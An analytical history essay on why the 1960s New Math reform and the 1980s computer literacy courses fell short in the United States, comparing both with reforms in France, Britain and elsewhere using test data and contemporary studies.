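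In practice, though, Fey was close to right. Before 1959 the foundation had supported only a few local programmes for elementary teachers, and its year-long institutes left them out altogether. The 1963 places went to about 1,700 experienced secondary teachers and supervisors, 50 newly certified secondary teachers and 110 college teachers, according to Delta-K's *Academic Year Institutes of the National Science Foundation* (1963). The country had about 1.1 million elementary teachers, roughly eight for every high school mathematics teacher (Raimi says ten). The 22,045 attendances equal about 2% of the elementary teachers, and this figure overstates the training in mathematics because many of the institutes taught other sciences.

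The foundation wrote in its 1965 annual report, which Howell quotes, that it had "deliberately concentrated on the training of high school teachers", because high school was where specialists first taught science as a separate subject. Cost must have mattered too. Training an elementary teacher for a summer cost about $1,000, slightly less than the average in the much larger programme for high school and college teachers. But training all 1.1 million elementary teachers would have cost about $1.1 billion, more than 40 times the larger programme's 1962 budget.

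The foundation hoped that the few teachers it trained would go home and train others. Districts also ran their own workshops, but the quality varied widely, and Howell compares some to book clubs. Television and film reached more people. NBC's *Continental Classroom* broadcast a mathematics course on about 175 stations in 1960–61, but it was meant for college students and secondary teachers. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics followed with ten half-hour films for elementary teachers in 1963. Of 147 teachers who answered a survey about the films, 78% called them good or excellent, though nobody tested what they had learned.

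In 1965 John Creswell of the University of Houston gave 120 questions on the new mathematics to 1,075 elementary teachers in five east Texas districts, all of whom had attended at least one workshop or in-service course. They averaged 56%. He gave the same test to 124 sixth graders, who averaged 65%. The comparison is unfair to some teachers, since first-grade teachers had little reason to remember exponents. But trainee teachers who had taken two college courses in the new material averaged 94%, so adults could evidently learn it with enough teaching.

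Elementary teachers often found out when they returned in September that they had to start a New Math programme immediately, according to Fey. The National Science Foundation had been more cautious. In a February 1960 letter, its director, Alan Waterman, and James Conant, the first chairman of its board, warned of "going too fast and too far" with elementary science before consulting people who knew the schools.

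### What teachers taught

In 1978 high schools still taught most of the content that the College Board commission had recommended for college-bound pupils. They taught plane and solid geometry together, usually combined trigonometry with advanced algebra, and covered inequalities throughout algebra. The proposals to teach probability and statistics and to unify the subject made little progress. Pupils learned some vocabulary from set theory, but algebra and geometry remained separate year-long courses.

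High schools had the advantage of teachers who specialised in mathematics, many of whom had been to an institute. It also helped that the new content came from the College Board and fitted inside courses that colleges already recognised. Projects that tried to break up the usual sequence of algebra, geometry and more algebra had a much harder time, because administrators first asked whether the new courses would satisfy college entrance requirements. Fey thinks administrators worried about this far more than necessary.

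In junior high schools the new books covered informal geometry, probability and algebra, but by 1978 the emphasis was moving back to fractions, decimals and percentages. The gap between the written and taught curriculum was widest in elementary schools. The books looked nothing like the drab arithmetic texts of the 1950s, yet most teachers spent a large majority of their lessons on whole numbers and fractions. Fey found almost no evidence of discovery teaching at any level. He admits that his evidence was thin, consisting of general opinion in the field and a few limited surveys.

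In 1975 the National Advisory Committee on Mathematical Education reported on its review of mathematics teaching from kindergarten to grade 12, which the National Science Foundation had funded. The committee believed that New Math had substantially improved the content of school mathematics and the attention to understanding, though it had not lived up to the hopes of 1960. But in the ordinary elementary classroom the committee described, mathematics took about 43 minutes a day, and pupils spent about half of that on written work. The whole class used one textbook, mainly as a source of exercises.

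Jack Price, John L. Kelley and Jonathan Kelley reached a similar conclusion in their 1977 survey of elementary schools. In Fey's summary, teachers still explained briefly and then set long periods of practice. John Kelley, a Berkeley mathematician, had no reason to play down the reform's reach, since he had been influential in Begle's group and had taught algebra on *Continental Classroom*.

Teachers did not always practise the principles they believed in. In *Beliefs and Practices*, Murphy (1972) had eight mathematics education experts in Michigan judge which teaching principles counted as modern, then asked 180 elementary teachers in 16 districts which of these they believed in and which they used day to day. The teachers' beliefs differed significantly from the experts', and their reported practice differed significantly from their own beliefs. Neither district size nor spending per pupil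 made a significant difference. Murphy relied on teachers' own reports, and people tend to describe their own work favourably, so observers might have found a wider gap.

Estimates of New Math's reach differ greatly. Hayden (1981), in *A history of the "new math" movement in the United States*, found that schools had widely adopted the programmes at every grade level by the mid-1960s. Raimi puts the share of American pupils with any significant exposure at only about 10%, but this is a guess, since no national body regularly checked what schools taught. Both could be right, because Hayden describes what schools adopted and Raimi describes what pupils were taught.

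## Did New Math fail, and why did the public turn against it?

Schools taught very different courses under the name New Math. American Heritage's *Whatever Happened to New Math?* reports that they were using an estimated 600 mathematics textbooks by the end of the 1960s. So whether New Math worked depends a good deal on which book a pupil had.

### What pupils learned

The first evaluations used schools' existing standardised tests and found little advantage for the new courses. The reformers then wanted tests that covered their own aims, which led to a problem Fey considers central to the controversy. If one course spends a month on fractions and another spends it on the properties of numbers, the choice of questions largely decides which course gets better results.

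The National Longitudinal Study of Mathematical Abilities tried to get round this by giving each textbook a profile of results instead of a single score. The School Mathematics Study Group ran the study from 1962 to 1967, with about 112,000 pupils in 1,500 schools across 40 states. Researchers tested one group every autumn and spring from grade 4 to grade 8, and another from grade 7 to grade 11. They followed a third group for three years from grade 10 and sent its members a questionnaire after high school. A panel of mathematics educators wrote the tests, which ranged from computation through comprehension and application to analysis. The project entry *School Mathematics Study Group (SMSG)* lists 23 reports from the study, including some on pupils' attitudes, teachers' backgrounds and the communities around the schools.

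Begle and James Wilson, the study's director, summarised the results in 1970. The Study Group's books generally did well. Some other modern textbooks did badly at every level, from computation to analysis, and most of these were much more formal and rigorous than the Study Group's. In the upper grades they gave more space to axioms and strict deduction, and apparently less to understanding the basic concepts.

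Begle was evaluating his own books, and because schools had chosen their own textbooks, the schools themselves may account for part of the difference. But he had no obvious reason to publicise the failure of other modern textbooks, which belonged to the movement he led. The result suggests that a course could explain the reasons behind arithmetic without harming pupils' arithmetic, and that a more abstract course could fail to produce even the understanding it was meant to teach.

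Alexander, Beamer and Higginson (1975), in *A Symposium on the Evaluation of Modern Mathematics Curricula*, reported that the teacher was the most important factor in the study, ahead of the textbook. However, the researchers could not identify what the effective teachers had in common, and a teacher who did well one year did not reliably do well the next. Some of what looked like good teaching may have been an easy class or luck. Kilpatrick (2009), in *The Mathematics Teacher and Curriculum Change*, still counts the teacher's pivotal role among the most compelling lessons of the period, but a district could not have used the 1975 study to decide whom to hire or what to train teachers in.

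At the symposium, held in Vancouver in August 1974, speakers from eleven countries broadly agreed that early trials of the new courses had gone well but that later evaluations, once many more schools had joined, were less impressive. They suggested three causes: secondary schools and universities were admitting a wider range of students just as the courses arrived, teachers had too little training, and nobody could say exactly what "modern mathematics" covered. Trials that begin with keen teachers and support from the textbook's writers also usually get better results than the wider use that follows.

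The best results came from pupils heading for college, who were also the most likely to do well under any course. American Heritage says that those who had been properly taught did at least as well on standardised tests as pupils from traditional courses, and felt more confident with complicated problems. Hayden, who reviewed Phillips's history of New Math for the Mathematical Association of America, recalls many college teachers telling him that their best-prepared students ever came from those years. Such memories are weak evidence, but they do not fit the popular belief that New Math failed everywhere.

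### The fall in test scores

By the mid-1970s many Americans had a simpler measure. Average scores on the SAT, a college entrance test marked from 200 to 800, had been falling for more than ten years. Glennon (1976), in *Some Issues in Elementary School Mathematics Education in the United States*, gives these figures:

| SAT result | 1962–63 | 1974–75 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, mathematics | 502 | 472 | −30 |
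| Average, verbal | 478 | 434 | −44 |
| Share above 600, mathematics | 20.2% | 16.4% | −3.8 points |
| Share above 600, verbal | 14.6% | 8.9% | −5.7 points |

The timing fit the accusation, since a seventeen-year-old who took the test in 1975 had started school in about 1963 and spent every grade in the New Math era. But verbal scores fell almost 50 percent more than mathematics scores, and teaching set theory is unlikely to have lowered them. Fey notes similar or worse declines in nearly every other school subject. Hayden points out that mathematics scores also kept falling after schools had gone back to basics.

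Part of the decline came from a change in who took the test. In 1977 a College Board panel chaired by Willard Wirtz, a former labour secretary, attributed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the fall up to 1970 to the growing number of test-takers from groups that tended to score lower. This change explains less of the decline after 1970. Schools were also trying methods other than New Math. Some had bought self-paced courses, in which each child worked alone through a sequence of units. Glennon cites a review of nearly 100 studies that found children were likely to learn less mathematics this way than in ordinary lessons.

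Mathematics scores might still have fallen less without New Math, but no national body had collected the yearly data that could settle the question. Critics had only the timing of the decline as evidence.

A second set of results came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal programme that tests samples of the population. Its first mathematics tests, in 1972–73, covered children of 9, 13 and 17 and adults aged 26 to 35. Only a third of the 13-year-olds could work out how long a 275-mile drive takes at 50 miles an hour. Another question asked which packet of rice was cheapest per ounce. The right answer, chosen by 34% of 17-year-olds and 39% of adults, was 28 ounces for 85 cents, at just over 3.0 cents an ounce. Almost half of every age group given the question chose the largest packet, 32 ounces for 99 cents, at about 3.1 cents an ounce.

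Glennon took the results as a sign of the "pathological state" of mathematics teaching. But the adults did only slightly better than the teenagers, and they had all finished elementary school by about 1960, before New Math reached those grades. Traditional arithmetic lessons had not taught most people to compare two prices either.

### The critics, from 1958 to 1973

The first complaints about New Math came from mathematicians, before scores fell. In 1958 *The Mathematics Teacher* printed an attack on the College Board commission's proposals by Morris Kline of New York University, and a defence by Albert Meder, the commission's executive director. Kilpatrick (2001), in *Where's the Evidence?*, calls the mathematics disputes of the 1960s "largely civil wars" because they were mostly between members of the same profession.

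In March 1962 about 75 mathematicians published a memorandum, *On the Mathematics Curriculum of the High School*, in two American journals. Kline led the effort. The signers included George Pólya, known for his books on solving problems, and André Weil, a founder of Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians who rewrote their subject in a very abstract style. The signers agreed that schools needed better mathematics, but they thought reformers were teaching it in the wrong order. They argued that pupils should meet many concrete cases before the general idea that unites them, because the idea is useless to someone who doesn't know the cases. They also worried that mathematicians, annoyed by educators who cared about method and neglected content, would focus on content and neglect method. Begle published a spirited reply the same year.

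The physicist Richard Feynman came to a similar view from the textbooks themselves. As a member of California's curriculum commission, he read every arithmetic book submitted for grades 1 to 8, which took up 18 feet of shelf and weighed 500 pounds. Feynman (1965), in *New Textbooks for the "New" Mathematics*, supported the reformers' aim of letting children reach an answer by any method that works, but he disliked unnecessary special vocabulary. A zookeeper who wants the sick lizards out of a cage, he wrote, doesn't need to ask for the intersection of the set of lizards with the set of sick animals. He also found chapters on sets that the books never put to use. California's approval mattered to publishers everywhere, yet Feynman later recalled that several commissioners had rated a book whose pages were blank because the publisher had not finished it.

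Lehrer's song came out in the same year and reached people who would never read a curriculum report. According to American Heritage, Lehrer first showed it to Beberman, who good-naturedly checked that the mathematics was right. The newspaper humorist Art Buchwald wrote a column called "Why Parents Can't Add". Both jokes worked because so many adults had tried and failed to help with homework. The American Heritage writer, a high school freshman in 1964, remembers that nobody in his family could help him and that he got through only with a tutor.

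Beberman was already worried, and in a talk to the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics he warned of "raising a generation of kids who can't do computational arithmetic", according to Raimi's chronology in the Nonpartisan Education Review, which dates the talk to 1964. American Heritage describes a similar warning at the council's 1966 meeting, where he predicted a national scandal. He thought elementary schools were adopting the new books without training their teachers and dropping the practice exercises that children still needed. He had added more drill to his own course in 1959, after hearing complaints from teachers in Illinois.

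Kline made the case against New Math to the general public in *Why Johnny Can't Add* (1973). It opens in a classroom where a teacher asks why 2 + 3 equals 3 + 2. The pupils say that both make 5, and the teacher corrects them, saying the reason is the commutative law of addition. Kline thought this showed what was wrong with the curriculum, because the pupils had given a good reason and the teacher had replaced it with the name of a rule. He wanted schools to teach mathematics through its uses in science and daily life. Begle answered that schools could not teach solutions to problems nobody had met yet, so a general understanding was the more practical preparation. His approach depended on pupils remembering what they learned and applying it to new problems, but he had little evidence that elementary pupils were doing either.

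The book sold very well, and schools were soon going "back to basics". Publishers who had advertised New Math in the 1960s now advertised basic skills. In October 1975 the National Institute of Education, a federal research agency, held a conference on basic mathematical skills in Euclid, Ohio, and several New Math leaders took part. By 1978 more than thirty states had taken steps towards minimum competency standards, which set the least a pupil must know, often to graduate. Fey thought this pessimism was a reaction to the "sky is the limit" mood of the 1960s, when reformers had asked how much mathematics a child could learn.

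### The content, the classroom or the politics

Kline blamed the content for all this. He and his allies thought the courses were too abstract and too full of symbols and deduction, with topics such as set theory and Boolean algebra that children didn't need. Dividing by a fraction shows what they objected to. Under the old method, pupils solved 3 ÷ 3/4 by turning the second fraction upside down and multiplying, so 3 × 4/3 = 4, and nobody explained why this works. Glennon describes a common New Math version that gives a reason for every step, starting from the fact that multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Pupils wrote the problem as a fraction with 3 on top and 3/4 underneath, then multiplied it by 4/3 over 4/3, which equals 1. The bottom became 3/4 × 4/3, which is 1, and the top became 3 × 4/3, which is 4.

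Glennon thought a well-taught child could follow this easily. But some educators judged the more rigorous courses suitable for only the top third or quarter of the pupils using them, and from the late 1960s some publishers toned down their books. The longitudinal study supports Kline's criticism of the most formal textbooks. It does not support his case against New Math as a whole, because the Study Group's books also covered sets and number properties, and their pupils did well. High schools also kept most of the College Board's new content after the movement collapsed.

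Fey reports a second explanation from other mathematics educators, who call New Math a "phantom culprit". Most elementary teachers went on teaching whole numbers and fractions, so New Math can't have ruined arithmetic for children who never studied it. This convincingly answers the charge over test scores, but it is a much weaker defence of the reform itself. In the Nonpartisan Education Review, Raimi compares the argument to the claim that Marxism has not failed because nobody has tried it, and says that it evades responsibility. The reform depended on elementary teachers learning new mathematics but trained only a few of them, so it was badly planned even if the textbooks were good.

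Raimi goes too far in the other direction when he calls the reform a "total failure" and says school mathematics was worse in 1975 than in 1955. He guesses that the reform reached only about a tenth of pupils, so it is unlikely to have caused a national decline. Calling it a total failure is consistent with that guess only if the failure was that it changed nothing.

New Math enraged parents even though it barely changed lessons. American Heritage estimates that 85% of schools had adopted some form of it by the mid-1970s. Parents saw the written curriculum in the textbook that came home, with its opening chapter on sets, and had no way to know that their child's teacher had skipped that chapter. A school could therefore get very little benefit from New Math and still face the full backlash.

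Phillips argued in TIME that "what had changed was not the math, but the politics." In 1960 Americans were willing to trust elite scientists with the curriculum. By the 1970s, after Vietnam, race riots and Watergate, they were much less willing to trust experts or federal programmes, and public concern had shifted from producing scientists to giving poor children an adequate education. Early Math Collaborative's *Math in School Shaped by Politics* quotes his observation that studies of test scores "routinely showed mixed" trends, while critics of New Math cited only the declines.

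The best evidence for Phillips's view is that Kline made much the same argument in 1958 and 1973, but it became a bestseller only the second time. Fey notes that the public was also attacking the language and social studies reforms of the 1960s, which had nothing to do with sets or base eight. Conservative members of Congress objected to federally funded social studies courses because they feared a national curriculum, and their objections made all curriculum funding harder to get. Fey adds that families and school districts were short of money in the 1970s, which made people impatient with anything that looked impractical.

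But politics can't be the whole explanation, because Beberman and 75 mathematicians had raised their doubts well before Watergate. Hayden objects that Phillips concentrates on the School Mathematics Study Group, which mainly influenced high schools, although the public quarrel was about commercial elementary textbooks. If distrust of experts had been enough to end a reform, the high school courses should have ended too, since the same experts had designed them. They survived because trained teachers taught them to older pupils, and few parents expected to help with advanced algebra. The loss of trust probably determined when the backlash came and how far it spread, but people also had real grounds for complaint because elementary schools were unprepared.

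### Whether a central ministry did better

France is a useful comparison because its education ministry could require schools to teach the new mathematics, while American reformers had to persuade them to. European reformers had met in 1959 at Royaumont, near Paris, where Jean Dieudonné, another Bourbaki mathematician, declared that "Euclid must go". Around the start of 1967 the French government set up a commission under the mathematician André Lichnerowicz. New syllabuses took effect in the first year of lower secondary school and the first year of the *lycée* in September 1969, and in primary schools in 1970. The first compulsory lessons thus began less than three years after the commission was set up. In the United States, the most influential project took about that long to write and test its first high school books, and districts could then ignore them.

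The content was more abstract than most of what American pupils saw. The 1971 syllabus for pupils of 13 and 14 defined a straight line as a set of points together with a family of ways of matching the points one-to-one with the real numbers. If f is one of the matchings, the family consists of all the functions a × f + b, where a and b are real numbers and a is not zero. The idea comes from laying a ruler along the line. Moving the ruler's zero mark adds b, and switching from inches to centimetres, or turning the ruler round, multiplies by a. The definition is correct, but pupils had to be comfortable with functions to understand it.

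Teacher training also lagged behind the lessons in France. The state created a network of university institutes, the IREMs, where working teachers could study the new mathematics and how to teach it. The first three opened in 1969, the year the lessons began, and the network took several more years to cover the country. Alexander and colleagues heard at Vancouver that Poland, also centrally run, would require every elementary teacher to watch a television course at 4 p.m. on a set day each week, and that the local superintendent would mark their assignments.

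The French backlash came just as quickly. In 1970 the Fields medallist René Thom asked in an essay whether modern mathematics was an educational and philosophical error. Physicists complained that pupils arrived unable to do the calculations they needed, and parents were as confused as American parents. The Lichnerowicz commission's work ended in 1973, the year Kline's bestseller came out. From 1977 new syllabuses brought back more calculation and more familiar geometry.

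French parents were not reacting to Watergate or to Washington, so the similar timing counts against a purely American explanation. A political explanation is still possible, because France had its own revolt against authority in May 1968. The French ministry clearly did better at getting the new mathematics into the syllabus everywhere, so an American child in a sceptical district may have been luckier. Nobody can say whether French pupils learned more or less. The only large-scale study described at Vancouver was the American one.

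The Netherlands changed its primary schools more cautiously. Raimi notes that people sometimes credit the mathematician Hans Freudenthal with saving Holland from New Math. Freudenthal thought children should start from problems they could picture and work towards abstractions, much as the 1962 memorandum had urged. In the 1970s his institute in Utrecht developed its primary lessons by trying them out in schools.

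## What did the computer literacy courses of the 1980s teach, and why did they fade?

In 1964, while New Math was spreading through American schools, the Dartmouth College mathematicians John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz created BASIC, a programming language for students who did not plan to become programmers. It ran on a time-sharing system, which let many people at separate terminals use one large computer at once. Undergraduates could use the system as freely as an open-shelf library.

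Kemeny expected some of these students to end up making policy. In 1966 he wrote that computers would influence every business and most private lives. Whether that influence was good or harmful, he argued, would depend on whether policymakers knew what computers could do or would "blindly trust the people who run the machines". According to *Computer Lessons*, a history of early school computing, this argument focused too narrowly on future leaders to justify putting computers in every school.

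Arthur Luehrmann, who also taught at Dartmouth, made a broader case. Many educators who liked computers wanted to use them to drill pupils in ordinary subjects, which they called computer-aided instruction. Luehrmann (1972), in *Should the Computer Teach the Student, or Vice-Versa?*, mocked this by imagining "Writing Assisted Instruction" in schools that never taught pupils to write. He also asked how much longer people would consider a "computer illiterate" educated. *Computer Lessons* credits him with the phrase "computer literacy". eLearningInside's *computer literacy what it was and eventually became* credits Andrew Molnar in 1978, but Luehrmann had the idea by 1972.

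By 1982 politicians were talking mainly about jobs and foreign competition. Japanese companies had already taken business from American car makers and were now competing in memory chips and computers. That year Congress held hearings on a tax break for companies that gave computers to schools, and one witness called Japan's progress in computer systems "a new 'Sputnik'". Al Gore, then a congressman from Tennessee, warned that without basic computer literacy the country might produce "a generation of occupational misfits".

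Parents had similar worries. According to Parker and Davey (2014), in *Computers in Schools in the USA*, Henry Jay Becker of Johns Hopkins University, who ran national surveys of school computing, found that one of their main concerns was that a child's future job might depend on being able to work with computers. The jobs argument was easier to sell than Kemeny's argument about power, and easier to check because it depended on what employers would need.

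### Half a year of keyboards, history and BASIC

A typical course mixed typing, general facts about computers, drill programs, word processing and a little programming. New Hampshire required every student graduating from 1988 onward to take a half-year course. Its guidelines, for example, recommended that teachers spend 45 to 55 days on operating a computer, 20 to 30 on programming and 10 to 20 on "awareness". Joyce (1992) reprints the timetable in *Computer competency of New Hampshire high school students*.

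In the awareness part, pupils learned the generations of computers and the people who developed them, and discussed privacy, copyright and the effect of computers on New Hampshire's economy. In the operating part, they learned to handle the equipment, load a program, type with some efficiency and produce a one-page document. Teachers could add databases and spreadsheets if there was time. For programming, pupils had to break a problem into steps, write instructions in a suitable language and correct the errors.

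Christopher Dede, a futurist at the University of Houston, said that early computer literacy courses were convenient because districts could teach the history and social effects of computers without buying much hardware (Snider, 1986, in *Computers*, Education Week).

Most of the programming was in BASIC, but many younger children used Logo, a language that Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) promoted. In Logo a child moves a pointer called a turtle, which draws a line behind it. Typing FORWARD 100 and then LEFT 90, four times over, draws a square. A child who types LEFT 60 instead sees at once that the corners are wrong and can work out why.

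Papert hoped that children with computers would learn most school subjects without formal lessons, as they learn to talk. But schools bought Logo because their new curricula required some programming and Logo was ready to use. By 1986 the company Papert and his colleagues formed had sold 150,000 copies for the Apple II alone. Advocates also expected Logo to improve children's planning and reasoning, but researchers had found little sign of this by then.

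The courses had very few machines. In 1985 American schools had about fifty pupils for every computer, according to *Computer Lessons*. If every machine had run six hours each school day with one pupil at a time, each pupil would have had 36 minutes a week. Pupils got much less than that. Becker's surveys in the early 1980s showed that in elementary schools with computers, only about one pupil in eight used one in an average week, for about 20 minutes, and some of those pupils were sharing.

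With so little time, teachers had to talk about computers more than pupils used them. Marc Tucker, who was directing a study of technology and education for the Carnegie Corporation, said in *First Assessment of Computer Competency To Focus on Skills* (Chion-Kenney, 1984) that a class with plenty of computers could change how it taught writing, but a class with few would only have time to learn about word processing.

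Schools often assigned computer literacy courses to science teachers who were new to the subject and had received only brief in-service training. New Hampshire was more generous than most states, giving 2,500 teachers a 40-hour course and an Apple IIe computer to keep. The course aimed to make them confident users and did not train them to teach computing. When the school district around Keene followed up with its participating teachers in 1987, 39% were using the computer for school-related purposes and 57% were using it only at home.

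### Twenty-six states in two years

By January 1986, 26 states and the District of Columbia had guidelines for computer literacy, up from six states two years earlier, according to a magazine survey that Snider reported. Nine of the states required schools to offer specific courses, usually with lessons in a programming language. Five required schools to offer an optional course. Only Arkansas, Vermont and the District of Columbia required schools to use computers across the general curriculum instead.

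A federally funded project on state technology policy found that governors hoping to attract high-tech companies tended to define computer literacy as something close to programming. Definitions written by educators were broader and gave more weight to communication and everyday skills. New York, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Texas all had required courses and were trying to attract high-tech industry.

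Schools were also buying computers fast. The share of American schools with computers for teaching rose from about 18% in 1981 to almost 96% in 1986, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Trends and Status of Computers in Schools* (1987), a study for Congress. Kindergartens, by comparison, took decades to spread. But a school could be counted as having computers if it had only one, and a state could publish a guideline long before its schools had enough machines or trained teachers to follow it.

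Some people saw that the rules might become outdated as quickly as the equipment. Gary Marx of the American Association of School Administrators warned that policies could "freeze schools into the 1985 state of technology". Critics worried most about requirements to teach particular programming languages. Many industry experts expected people to be programming computers in ordinary English within ten years. It took nearly forty, so although the experts were right about the direction, their timing was too far off to help anyone planning a course.

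### What pupils knew in 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which had tested Americans' arithmetic in the 1970s, gave its first test of computer skills in spring 1986. Tucker chaired the seven-member committee that designed it, and Luehrmann was also a member. Tucker wanted to measure what pupils could do with a computer and said that "computing is not a spectator sport". But pupils took the test with pencil and paper, because supplying enough computers would have cost too much.

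About 24,000 pupils in grades 3, 7 and 11 took part, according to Rothman (1988), in *‘Computer Competence’ Still Rare Among Students*. The results came out two years later as *Computer Competence: The First National Assessment*. Pupils in all three grades averaged below 50%, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting to know computers, sort of, in America's schools* (1988) reported. Joyce gives the eleventh-grade averages by topic:

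| Topic | Average score, grade 11 |
|---|---|
| Word processing | 72.2% |
| General knowledge of computers | 64.8% |
| Graphics | 60.7% |
| Databases | 53.4% |
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% |
| Programming | 29.9% |
| All questions | 46.2% |

The programming questions were not hard by the standards of a programming course. One showed a two-line BASIC program, PRINT 5 * 7 and PRINT 5 + 7, and pupils had to choose what the computer would print. The answer is 35 and then 12, because the computer does each calculation before printing the result. A spreadsheet question showed a lemonade stand's costs, with a column for each month from May to August and a row for each ingredient. Pupils had to choose how to find the total cost of lemons, and the correct answer was to add the cells in the lemon row.

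Most of the published sample questions offered four choices, so a pupil guessing every time would get about 25% right. The average eleventh grader did only a little better than that on spreadsheets and programming.

These scores are weak evidence about the new courses. Two-thirds of the pupils had never written a program, so most were failing questions on something nobody had taught them. The test also took place only a few months after the count of 26 states, and New Hampshire's rule did not yet apply to any graduating class. The results show that the country was starting from a low level, but not whether the state requirements worked.

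The survey of school computer coordinators, the staff in charge of computer studies, is better evidence of a weakness in the campaign. A third of the coordinators for grade 3 said they were inadequately prepared to teach the subject, as did a quarter of those for grade 7 and a tenth of those for grade 11. Yet about two-thirds of the coordinators for grades 3 and 7, and 85% of those for grade 11, rated themselves good or very good at using a computer. Many evidently felt able to use a computer but not to teach computer studies, which is not surprising, since few universities had offered computer science degrees until shortly before then.

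About 30% of pupils had a computer at home, and more than half of these said they had done most of their computer learning there. In grade 11, pupils whose families owned a computer averaged 52.7% on the test, against 43.5% for the rest. Families with computers were richer on average, and children from richer families tend to do better on most tests, so the computer itself may account for only part of the gap. Gregory Anrig, the president of the company that ran the test, thought that schools serving minority pupils had to make up for the advantages other children got at home.

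Schools gave pupils few chances to use computers in other lessons. In grade 3, 53% of pupils had used one in a mathematics class, but in grade 11 only 29% had.

New Hampshire later provided a rough test of whether a compulsory course helped. In autumn 1991 Joyce gave the same questions to 168 final-year pupils in ten of the state's high schools, almost all of whom had taken the course. They scored significantly above the 1986 national average, and he concluded that the requirement worked. However, his pupils were at the start of grade 12, while the national sample was tested at the end of grade 11, five years earlier, when computers were much less common. He also had no group of New Hampshire pupils who hadn't taken the course, so it may have been useful or may have added little to what teenagers were picking up anyway.

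### Britain sold a computer to viewers, and France bought one for schools

The BBC's Computer Literacy Project started with adults at home. Viewers of its first television series, *The Computer Programme*, could buy the BBC Micro, the machine they saw on screen, and write their own BASIC programs on it. The Cambridge company Acorn made it to the BBC's specification. Schools that took up the government's half-price offer could choose the BBC Micro or a computer from another British company, Research Machines. The separate Microelectronics Education Programme, which ran until 1986, set up regional centres to train teachers and develop software.

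Acorn sold more than a million BBC Micros, far more than planned. The project put a computer that people could program into British homes and schools. Many British programmers remember it as their start, though they are the people for whom it worked best. School lessons moved towards office software, as they did in America. In 2012 the education secretary, Michael Gove, withdrew England's information technology curriculum, calling it dull and out of date, and in 2014 programming became compulsory from the age of five.

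France tried to do in one year what Britain had spread over several. In January 1985 the prime minister, Laurent Fabius, announced *Informatique pour tous* ("computing for all"). A chapter by the historian Clémence Cardon-Quint in *How Computers Entered the Classroom, 1960–2000* (edited by Flury and Geiss, 2023) traces the decision through government archives. The plan called for more than 100,000 workstations, mostly in primary schools, and for 14,000 small networks in which one professional computer served several cheap home computers.

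The official aims were to teach pupils, train teachers and give the public access to the machines outside lessons. The government had other motives too. It faced a general election in March 1986, and President François Mitterrand wanted to restore confidence after an economic policy and a school reform had failed. The government also owned two struggling electronics companies, Thomson and Bull.

Early supporters of the plan had wanted to use Apple's new Macintosh, to be built in France under a French brand, because they thought it was three years ahead of its rivals. Ministers chose French equipment instead. The main teachers' union backed the project even though it considered Thomson's machines completely outdated.

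The plan cost 1.89 billion francs, about 70% more than all the new spending the education ministry had won for schools and universities that year. Parliament had already passed the 1985 budget, so the government leased the equipment and charged most of the cost to the post and telecommunications budget. Auditors later criticised the arrangement as expensive.

Ministers knew from earlier schemes that machines without trained teachers would fail, and for the first time the finance ministry agreed to pay teachers to attend courses during their holidays. Four teachers volunteered for every place. But the courses concentrated on programming in BASIC, and schools had little good software to use afterwards. In July 1986 a senior school inspector reported that teaching with the computers had got off to a slow and disappointing start. By then the socialists had lost the election. The new government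 changed direction, but the state went on paying for the equipment until 1989.

As with New Math, French ministers could move quickly. They bought the hardware within a year, but that was too little time to produce good software or work out what primary teachers should do with the computers. Advocates of school computing still credit the plan with making people aware that computers mattered, and blame the change of government for cutting it short. Cardon-Quint concludes more cautiously that computers reached thousands of schools, but not necessarily their classrooms.

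### Why programming for everyone faded

American schools kept their computer courses but gradually took the programming out of them. By 1987, the Office of Technology Assessment reported, the original focus on computer literacy and programming had given way to the idea of the computer as a tool for learning in every subject. Early courses had concentrated on programming partly because the teachers who promoted them were enthusiasts, and partly because schools could buy little educational software, so classes without any had to write their own programs.

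Better software took away a reason for teaching programming. Luehrmann (2002), in *Should the computer teach the student…*, blamed VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, for much of the decline of his idea that pupils should learn to program. Pupils had worked hard to write procedures that sorted a list, searched it and printed a table of results. A spreadsheet did all this in a minute, and pupils asked what the point of programming was. Luehrmann thought this was a good question that most programming teachers could not answer.

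Luehrmann argued that a short program can show whether someone understands an idea. At Dartmouth his first-year students wrote programs of 10 or 20 lines to plot orbits. The program stores a planet's position and velocity, then repeatedly calculates the pull of gravity from the distance to the sun, changes the velocity slightly and moves the planet a little way. If a student has misunderstood Newton's laws, the planet will go somewhere absurd. A spreadsheet can also do the arithmetic, but the student still has to know what to calculate. Luehrmann therefore wanted programming taught in physics and mathematics lessons rather than in a separate class, but this would have required teachers of every subject to learn to program.

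He also blamed the College Board's Advanced Placement exam in computer science, which lets high school pupils earn college credit. He had written to the board in 1980 to oppose the exam, which began in 1984. It tested what first-year computer science students learn at college, so high schools designed their programming classes for future specialists. By 2002 only a tiny fraction of pupils took these classes, and most of those who did were boys.

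Luehrmann was a partner in a company that published computer literacy textbooks, so he had a stake in everyone being taught to program. His account of spreadsheets fits what officials and teachers reported at the time. The exam is a weaker explanation, because it does not explain the change in the lower grades and because interest in programming careers was already falling. The share of new American college students who planned to become programmers or systems analysts dropped by more than half in the two years to autumn 1985.

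Critics had also attacked the argument about jobs. In 1986 Tucker said that most people who used computers were not programmers, and compared the literacy course to offering a "course on pencil" in response to the pencil's invention. A study for the National Commission for Employment Policy, a federal advisory body, found that few workers needed much training in computer skills and that most learned them in brief sessions on the job. The labour statistician Harold Goldstein put the figure at more than 85% of workers who used computers, based on a survey he carried out in 1985. He had also worked on the commission's study, so the two findings are not independent. He doubted that general lessons given years in advance would help, because pupils would forget them.

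Goldstein's figure is evidence against the fear that schoolchildren without a computer course would be unemployable, but it is weaker evidence that school courses were useless. Almost nobody working in 1985 had been able to take one, so people had to learn on the job whether or not that was the best way. The survey also covered only workers who already used a computer in their jobs, so it left out anyone who had failed to get such a job for lack of skill.

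Tucker had mocked the programming course, but he did not share Goldstein's calm about the 1986 test results. He thought every pupil needed to use a computer well, whatever work they later did, because it was a powerful aid to thinking. He objected to programming as the main way of teaching computer use. Marvin Cetron, who wrote a book on future schools for the administrators' association, set a lower standard. He thought pupils should be able to start a computer and do routine maintenance without knowing how it works, as people do with a car.

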